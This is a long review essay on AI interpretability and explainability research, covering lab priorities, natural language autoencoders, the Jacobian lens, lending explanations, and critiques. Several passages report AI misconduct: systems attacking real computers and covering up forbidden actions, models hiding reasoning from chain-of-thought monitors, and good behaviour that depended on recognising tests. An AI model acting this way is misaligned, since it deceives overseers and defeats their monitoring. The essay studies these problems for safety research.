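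The team is also interested in using a model's internals to change what it learns. In one method, researchers remove the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so that the model finds a solution that doesn't depend on it. The team expects any such method to fail under enough training pressure. Astral Codex Ten explains why with the example of a developer who penalises a model for using one direction that represents cats. If thinking about cats still helps the model do its tasks, training may move the concept to another direction that isn't penalised. These methods also have to work better than improving the training data.

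### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun new studies of model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

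His first listed reason is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, people who read only the text will see less of it.

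Lindsey also argues that there is now more misconduct to investigate. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why and explain it to the public. The explanation often depends on how the model interpreted its situation. In one set of incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

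He also wants to understand how training generalises, or how what a model learns in some situations affects how it behaves in others. Developers would like to predict how training will affect a model's alignment before they train it.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both want to investigate particular cases of model misconduct and to monitor activations for signs of further misconduct. Google DeepMind still regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and Lindsey presents his team's move as a change of emphasis.

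Google DeepMind's team studies current models mainly as stand-ins for more dangerous future ones. It distinguishes this work from "applied interpretability", which takes a present-day use as its objective, and it wants results within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. Lindsey, by contrast, has a much shorter horizon and argues that present-day safety work itself needs interpretability.

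They also seem to disagree about the chain of thought, which Google DeepMind treats as a first resort and Anthropic increasingly distrusts. This is probably mostly because the two statements were made a year apart. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that changes in training could easily make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If that is now happening, researchers who follow the rule of using the simplest method that works will return to white-box methods more often, because reading the text will no longer work.

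### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published two new white-box tools in 2026 that turn activations into words. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, produces ordinary prose, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complex output that takes a trained researcher to interpret.

It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the original.

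A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, because it has never met one there. So Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with a warm-up. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at each cut, and have another Claude model summarise the text so far. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The main training then repeats four steps:

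1. Take an activation h from a new piece of text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an imitation, ĥ, and measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to shrink the error, and adjust the verbalizer so that it writes low-error descriptions more often.

The researchers score the autoencoder by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variation. The warm-up alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

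These steps don't reward a description for being true, or even readable, so in principle the two models could develop a code that people can't read. The warm-up discourages this, and so does a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer's writing can drift. Some descriptions still contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They therefore look for repeated themes when they read the descriptions.

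The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured anything the model used. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled, but it should not have worked at all if the description had no connection to the model's plan.

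The descriptions can also point researchers toward the cause of a problem. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens as a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The lens produces a list of words rather than a description, and it doesn't need a second model.

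The method measures how a small change to the activations at one layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, which determine the model's next word. For small changes, the effect is roughly proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix can describe it. The matrix for a single prompt combines what the model generally tends to output when a concept is active with what it is using the concept for at that moment. Averaging over many prompts separates the two.

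Suppose a direction in the activations represents France, and a researcher measures how a small shift along it changes the scores of three words. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a capital | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Asks for a currency | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Describes a holiday | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On the first prompt alone, the direction looks as if it means "Paris". On average, "France" comes out on top, and its lead would grow with more prompts, since few texts ask for a capital or a currency. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts. Within each prompt, they also averaged over every position where the nudge could happen and every later position where it could have an effect:

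J = average of ∂(final activations at position t′) / ∂(activations at this layer, position t), for t′ at or after t.

To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's own conversion from final activations to word scores. They then look at the highest-scoring words. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the conversion directly, which assumes that every layer represents things in the same way. That assumption fails in earlier layers, where the logit lens produces gibberish.

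When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. In the middle layers, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed these representations in other experiments, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that it relies on them for such reasoning.

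The basic lens can only identify concepts that match a single token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also misses most of what a model represents. Finding "manipulation" on the list gives an investigator a useful lead, but its absence does not rule manipulation out.

### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

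The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, accepts the appeal of this approach but thinks researchers who follow it are likely to fail. Interpretability can succeed by teaching people something true about a model or by improving some measure of safety, and a project may do only one of these. Working with internals is slow and takes a lot of resources. If researchers must also beat less demanding methods that ignore internals, yogesh argues, only projects that raised a score will survive, and eventually nobody will ask separately whether researchers learned anything from them.

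yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which he thinks may fail on both counts. Nobody can trace a sentence in a description back to a particular part of the activation, so it explains little about the mechanism. And since the verbalizer is itself a language model, it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and a safety team could end up monitoring thoughts that the model never had. The rabbit experiment is a partial answer, because a researcher predicted from a description what an intervention would do and was right about half the time. The complaint about tracing still stands.

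Google DeepMind argues that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to find it, which they could not do well without learning something about the model. A team that claims to understand a behaviour can also test this by predicting the smallest prompt change that will stop it, then trying that change. For projects like these, Google DeepMind thinks the prediction matters more than beating rival methods.

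This answer is good but limited. The same post says that interpretability contributes to safety mostly through new methods, and that it is crucial to compare these with simpler ones. Most projects would therefore still face the comparison that worries yogesh.

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter whom others call Richard raises a broader objection. He doubts that anyone can plan a breakthrough by working backwards from its benefits, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before developing them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work.

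Google DeepMind grants that Richard's side might be right about where the biggest discoveries come from, and says its own members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It wants some of the field to continue such research. But it argues that the next researcher to choose a project would do more good by being pragmatic, because too many already follow their curiosity, though it finds the balance hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers do pragmatic work, but this is a loose count, since its list of names includes Amodei.

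The best evidence for the objection comes from Google DeepMind's own account of Lindsey's team. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They arrived at a testable question only after that, which was whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind says the project might not have succeeded if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

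It attributes the success to the team's good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where almost any line of enquiry may lead to a finding. It still recommends the two-week limit to most researchers, because they have no such access. By that reasoning, the people best placed to make unplanned discoveries work inside the companies. Lindsey's team now spends more of its time on work that should produce useful results within 18 months.

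## The case for explanations that serve users, customers and regulators

In the trustworthy-AI tradition, an explanation is good if someone who must respond to a model's decision can act on the explanation. This person may be someone the decision affects, an operator who uses the model's advice, or an auditor or regulator who checks it.

Different people need different explanations of the same decision. Luss, in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a talk from IBM Research, contrasts a loan officer, who needs to understand why an algorithm accepted an application, with a rejected applicant, who wants to know what she could have done differently. A feature attribution may be enough for the officer. The applicant is better served by a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. To find it, a method searches for an altered application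 x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ the pass mark,

where x is her real application and f is the bank's scoring model. If the pass mark in the earlier loan example were 1.2, one fewer missed payment would have been enough, as would another 16,000 in income. She can't undo a missed payment, however, so the answer is useful only if the method knows which inputs she can change. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues make this point in *Position* (2026): a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless, for instance if it tells someone to change her age.

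Auditors and developers usually want to check a model's general behaviour, and the tradition's best-known success here involved a model that people could read directly. In 2015 Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It added up a separate term for each input:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

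Some versions of the model also had terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor could inspect each term on its own, and the one for asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. Reading the model exposed the fault, which testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have done, and the developers could then remove the term.

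Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer models like this where feasible. But nobody knows how to build a large language model that people can read this way, so companies that sell language models have to explain them after training.

### What the companies study

IBM has a broad programme in this tradition. IBM Research lists explainable AI, fairness and accountability, adversarial robustness, privacy and AI testing among its subjects. A simple fairness test divides one group's approval rate by another's, so rates of 30% and 50% give a ratio of 0.6. A robustness test checks whether small or hostile changes to an input change the result.

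IBM's older explanation toolkit, AI Explainability 360, offered eight methods and two ways of scoring explanations when Luss presented it. According to the *AI Explainability 360 Toolkit*, IBM arranged the methods by where they fit in model building. It also added simplified versions of algorithms, tutorials and a web demo because practitioners often need help choosing a method.

In November 2025 IBM published a second toolkit, *ICX360*, for language models (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025). It explains a model's output by the context the model received, meaning the user's prompt and any documents supplied with it. Suppose a customer-service model reads a ten-page policy and says no refund is available. A black-box method can test the model on altered copies of the policy, much as LIME does, to find the parts that most affect the answer. A white-box method can instead use gradients, which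 measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's representation of each word.

This lets a customer-service manager check whether the answer came from the right clause, but it does not show whether the model understood the clause or merely repeated its wording. Wei and colleagues also provide a tutorial on jailbreaks, so part of a toolkit for explaining products can serve safety work too.

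The programme also includes documentation. In December 2025 IBM Research announced standard documentation cards for benchmarks. They build on model cards, which Google researchers helped popularise in 2019 and which briefly describe a model's purpose, tests and limits. The same month, IBM publicised a Stanford ranking that put its Granite models first for transparency. Transparency here mainly means that a company discloses how it built and tested a model, and that information may not explain to a customer why the model refused her.

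Some of IBM's recent work has moved from explanation to other topics. IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* lists 2026 publications on making AI agents reliable and on finding prompts that get past image generators' safeguards. IBM says it regularly builds this research into its Watson products.

Other large companies have built similar tools. Microsoft's InterpretML, released in 2019, includes a model with separate terms like those in the pneumonia example. Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in 2020 so that its cloud customers could calculate SHAP attributions and compare outcomes between groups. The same year, Google released the Learning Interpretability Tool for examining language models. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also criticised the field, and *Position* has co-authors from all three companies.

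Companies have been less consistent in supporting the teams that review products. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In January 2024, *Wired* reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which had checked projects against the company's AI principles.

Most of these tools measure things that engineers can calculate. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and concluded that academic researchers also often favour technical precision over social and ethical considerations. They describe trustworthiness as a contested concept, "shaped by those with the power to define it". A company that chooses its own fairness ratio and explanation method has some of that power, which is one reason for regulators to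 set minimum duties.

### What the law requires

In its voluntary framework, NIST asks organisations to explain, validate and document their models and to interpret each system's output in context. It also advises them to fit the description of a system to the user's role, knowledge and skill, the same principle that Luss sets out.

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties, most of them for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, from the organisation that made it. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant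 effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical force before those dates. Long and colleagues trace the older principle behind it to the EU's expert group, which held that people should be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives.

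American lenders have had a more specific duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer's application must normally send a written notice containing:

- the decision;
- the lender's name and address;
- a statement that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending;
- the name and address of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance;
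- the specific reasons for the refusal, or a notice that the applicant may ask for them.

The reasons a lender gives must be true and must be the principal ones. If the lender used a scoring system, it may cite only factors the system scored, and it may not omit a principal factor because the connection to creditworthiness looks odd. It can't just tell the applicant that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

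The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, as the attribution in the loan example did, or with the points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two comparisons may rank the factors differently, and the law accepts either, so a lawful explanation may not be the only correct one.

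A rejection notice can be lawful without being much use. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, and it need not tell the applicant how much the factor counted or what would have changed the decision. Luss's rejected applicant, who wants to know what to do differently, would learn little from such a notice. But if it cites missed payments and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute.

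### Do explanations improve decisions?

Companies also market explanations as a way to help people make decisions. A doctor or loan officer who sees the model's reasons should, in theory, follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers can test this by giving people the same advice with and without an explanation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, reports some of the most careful experiments in this area. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some saw the model's formula while others saw only its output, and the model appeared to use either two features of the apartment or all eight.

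In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the simple formula guessed the predictions more accurately, so they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because on average it was better than they were.

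The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. Its price was therefore far too high for one of the two, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who couldn't, even though the formula showed the $350,000 that caused the error. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model.

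Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were busy with the formula from noticing the strange apartment, and their later experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, those who then saw the formula corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When participants saw a short on-screen warning that an apartment was unusual, the harm from transparency essentially disappeared, so the warning protected people from the mistake better than the full formula did.

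These participants were laypeople recruited online, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. But the eight-feature formula was far simpler than most commercial models, and the people who saw it made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

### When the explanation has to beat a confidence score

Earlier researchers had often reported that explanations helped. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

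Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned bonuses for exceeding 90% and 95%, so they could not earn a bonus by copying the AI. The explanations used LIME to highlight influential words in the reviews, or gave a written argument for an answer to a logic question. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, but no explanation.

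| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers added nothing to that improvement. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and those written by an expert did no better than the automatic ones.

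The average hides two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

The confidence score was also a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. In each set of 50 reviews the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were in the 25 reviews where it was least confident. Someone who took more care when confidence was low would have known where to look for nearly all of the errors. An explanation has to add useful information beyond the confidence score, and a list of influential words usually doesn't.

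Participants liked the explanations more than their own results warranted. On the beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence score found its help useful, compared with 70% of those given expert-written explanations that included a counter-argument whenever the AI's confidence was low. A vendor that surveyed its customers would conclude that the explanations worked. Mehrotra and colleagues note that researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean both a property of a system and people's perception of it, and an explanation can improve the perception without changing the system.

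### The combined evidence

The broadest recent test is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pooled the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of the studies, people chose from a fixed set of answers. Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

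| Comparison | Participants | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Vendors would prefer to quote the first figure, but it includes everything the AI's prediction contributes. The second measures only the effect of the explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, where the spread in accuracy among people with AI help was five or six percentage points, a difference of 0.09 would be about half a point, or one more correct review in every 200.

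Even that estimate may be too high. Haag also rated the studies for flaws that could bias their results, such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Haag found no significant differences between types of explanation, so his results give little support to the idea that designers have been using the wrong kind. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. He thinks the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. This is plausible and agrees with the apartment experiments, where a warning that fitted the problem worked, but his data can't confirm it because few of the studies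 measured fit.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied on the AI more when its prediction came with an explanation written by a language model. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is a concern for companies that plan to have chatbots justify their own advice, because language models are good at sounding convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice on visual reasoning tasks and found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction itself. The additional formats did not differ significantly, though average accuracy was highest when people saw the AI's probabilities.

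All this is strong evidence against the common claim that explaining a model's advice makes the operator's decisions noticeably better. It is much weaker evidence about whether explanations help the other people they are supposed to serve. The rejected borrower needs reasons she can check or contest, not help deciding whether to trust the model. A study of whether explanations help her would measure how often applicants find errors, win appeals or succeed the next time, and Haag's measure of accuracy captures none of these. For developers and auditors, the evidence is largely cases such as the asthma term and the newsgroup classifier, which show that an explanation can expose a serious fault but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

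### Explanations that nobody uses

Moshkovitz and colleagues, themselves researchers in the field, argue in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" and that people often generate them and then throw them away. The researchers blame the field for inventing methods before deciding what the methods are for.

They first used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% each contained a formal definition of their goal or included a user study. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The check was small, so the percentages are rough, but no plausible error rate would explain the gap between 77% and 11%. The sample leaves out conferences on human-computer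 interaction, where user studies are more common.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, used by 71%, but those users named 16 different techniques. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Only three of the 34 named legal compliance as a main goal. This suggests that legal compliance accounts for less of the demand for explanations than vendors imply, although a survey of bank compliance officers would surely have had different results.

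The survey partly contradicts the headline claim. Just over three-quarters of respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, often in understanding data or debugging models. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people who found the methods useful were more likely to take part, and that practitioners sometimes praise explanations they have misunderstood. Both points are fair, and the experiments with beer reviews show that satisfaction and benefit can differ widely. But the same points mean the survey can't support the word "rarely" either, though it does show that people use these methods without knowing whether they work.

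Their remedy is a checklist for anyone who writes or reviews a paper on explainability:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it wants to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
3. Does it test whether the explanation matches the model's actual behaviour?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Does it test the method on that use, with the people who would rely on it?

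The fifth item is the most demanding, because user studies are slow and expensive. As a cheaper complement, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose automatic measures that researchers have first checked against people's performance on a particular task. For example, a measure of stability would count in a method's favour only after someone had shown that stable explanations help auditors find faults. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly insists on proxy tasks for its own work, though these come from safety problems rather than from customers.

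One objection is that machine learning has usually advanced by trying things first and finding the theory later. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that early deep-learning researchers could at least see their accuracy scores rising, whereas explainability researchers have no comparable sign of progress. This is the paper's best argument. It also explains why they exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding, since researchers doing that work promise users nothing.

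The checklist applies to what researchers publish, but the organisations that use explanations are also part of the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that most methods reveal something about a model without specifying who may change what as a result. A developer can retrain a model after seeing a bad explanation, but a doctor or loan officer usually can't. If their employer also discourages them from overruling the model, even an excellent explanation will only show them the model's error without helping them avoid it.

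## The case for putting safety effort elsewhere

A company can make a model safer without understanding how it works, by testing its behaviour, keeping dangerous material out of its training data, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting what it can do. Sceptics think such work deserves much of the money and talent that now go to interpretability. Some doubt that anyone can explain a large model at all, and others think explanation is the wrong goal even if it is possible.

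### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against reverse-engineering AI models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published a month after Amodei's essay. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, or about a kilobyte. An explanation that fits in mind would therefore have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If so short a description captured what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with a far smaller one that did the same.

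Another worry is that a summary of a model keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions, and dangerous behaviour is often an exception. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an explanation that omits this will still look excellent, because it will predict the model correctly on the other 999,999.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is normal for complex systems, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver may be unable to say why she chose one parking space over another. Likewise, a model may contain no short chain of reasons for researchers to find.

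Sharkey and colleagues, who mostly work on interpretability, report results that support part of this. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Another study found that a circuit could match a model's average performance on a task but still be a poor guide to the model's behavior on individual examples.

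But the compression argument is about explaining everything at once. A narrower question, such as "Did the model behave well because it recognised a test?", has a one-word answer, however large the model is. Sharkey and colleagues think it may be enough to describe the components that are active in the situations that worry an evaluator. Even a crude detector that can't distinguish deceiving from recognising deception would help, because it would flag real deception along with the harmless cases. Nor would anyone have to memorise a full inventory, since software could search it.

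This is a good defence of narrow investigations such as Google DeepMind's. It is a weaker defence of Amodei's brain scan, because a scan can only be as thorough as its inventory of the model's parts, and the GPT-4 result suggests that GPT-4's inventory was missing a lot. The deeper disagreement is over whether a large model divides into parts that people can understand separately. Engineers can maintain an airliner even if none of them understands all of it, because its parts have separate jobs. If a model's behaviour comes from very many weak interactions, a list of its parts will explain much less.

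Researchers in explainable AI have had a similar argument. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says developers should build models that people can read directly, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself and any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. One study doesn't outweigh the near-zero average in Haag's pooled results, but an explanation can leave things out and still be useful, as long as it doesn't leave out the danger.

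In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar suspects that explanations will never catch up with increasingly complex models. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather fund representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It starts from patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. One of their reasons is that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any one part.

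In a common version, researchers write pairs of inputs, one showing the behaviour they want and the other showing its opposite. They run both through the model, record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, and average the difference over all the pairs:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻).

Researchers steer a model by replacing an internal activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when he insists it was only stress. Adding a direction for standing by an honest assessment should make the chatbot less likely to give in.

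Hendrycks and Hiscott say top-down methods have made models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. These are white-box methods, so they object to bottom-up research rather than to looking inside models. Their worry about exceptions also applies to their own proposal, since Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to derive them.

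Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They cite a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers took months to identify a group of components involved in one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list saliency maps among the failures, some of which barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. The saliency map result is weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability, which Olah had already distinguished from saliency maps.

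Hendrycks and Hiscott were too pessimistic about looking inside models, and their assessment of its results is now out of date. Anthropic has since used activations to show that a model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and to trace replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. But it got both results by reading or changing whole patterns of activations, without tracing circuits, so Hendrycks and Hiscott have so far been largely right that research should start with those patterns.

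### Is opacity the problem?

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan raised an objection that would apply even if interpretability worked perfectly. People usually want to understand how a model works for some further reason, such as making it fair or safe. She argued that people who call opacity the problem are "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself" (quoted by Sharkey and colleagues) and overlooking other solutions.

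Hatherley and colleagues apply three problems from her work to medicine. A doctor who can't follow a model's reasoning may not be justified in accepting its advice, may not notice that it discriminates, and may have no rational way to decide which judgment is right when she disagrees with it.

A hospital can address all three without an explanation. It can publish the model's accuracy on similar patients and compare its error rates between groups. For disagreements, it can check who was right in past cases where the model and the hospital's doctors disagreed. If the model was right in 70 of 100 such cases, the doctor has a reason to defer to it even though she doesn't know how it works.

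The same reasoning applies to safety. A company that fears its model could help someone make a biological weapon can try to keep the relevant knowledge out of the model, rather than treat the problem as one of opacity and look for where the model stores that knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related data, and the researchers didn't need to know how the models worked inside. However, filtering takes a lot of computing power, and a model with web access can look up what it never learned.

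Krishnan's argument is strongest where people can measure the outcome they care about, and weaker where the records are misleading. Testing against past records did not reveal the pneumonia model's fault, which people found by reading the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a useful middle position for medicine. He thinks opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep a model from working reliably in new settings or keep doctors and machines from making good decisions together. Like Krishnan, he judges transparency by its purpose, but his account still leaves a use for interpretability. Lending is a different kind of exception, because the law entitles a rejected borrower to specific reasons, and a good accuracy record is no substitute for them.

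Safety test results can be especially misleading, since a model that recognises a test can influence them. Behavioural tests also can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, only that it has one, as Barez and colleagues point out. A company could respond by restricting the model instead of investigating it, so Krishnan's advice to look for other solutions still applies. She is right that researchers should name the harm before choosing a method, but for some harms, looking inside the model will be one of the few methods available.

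### Easy tasks and missing rivals

According to Sharkey and colleagues, critics say that interpretability researchers have failed to produce competitive techniques, left rival methods that don't use interpretability out of their tests, and judged their own tools by lenient standards.

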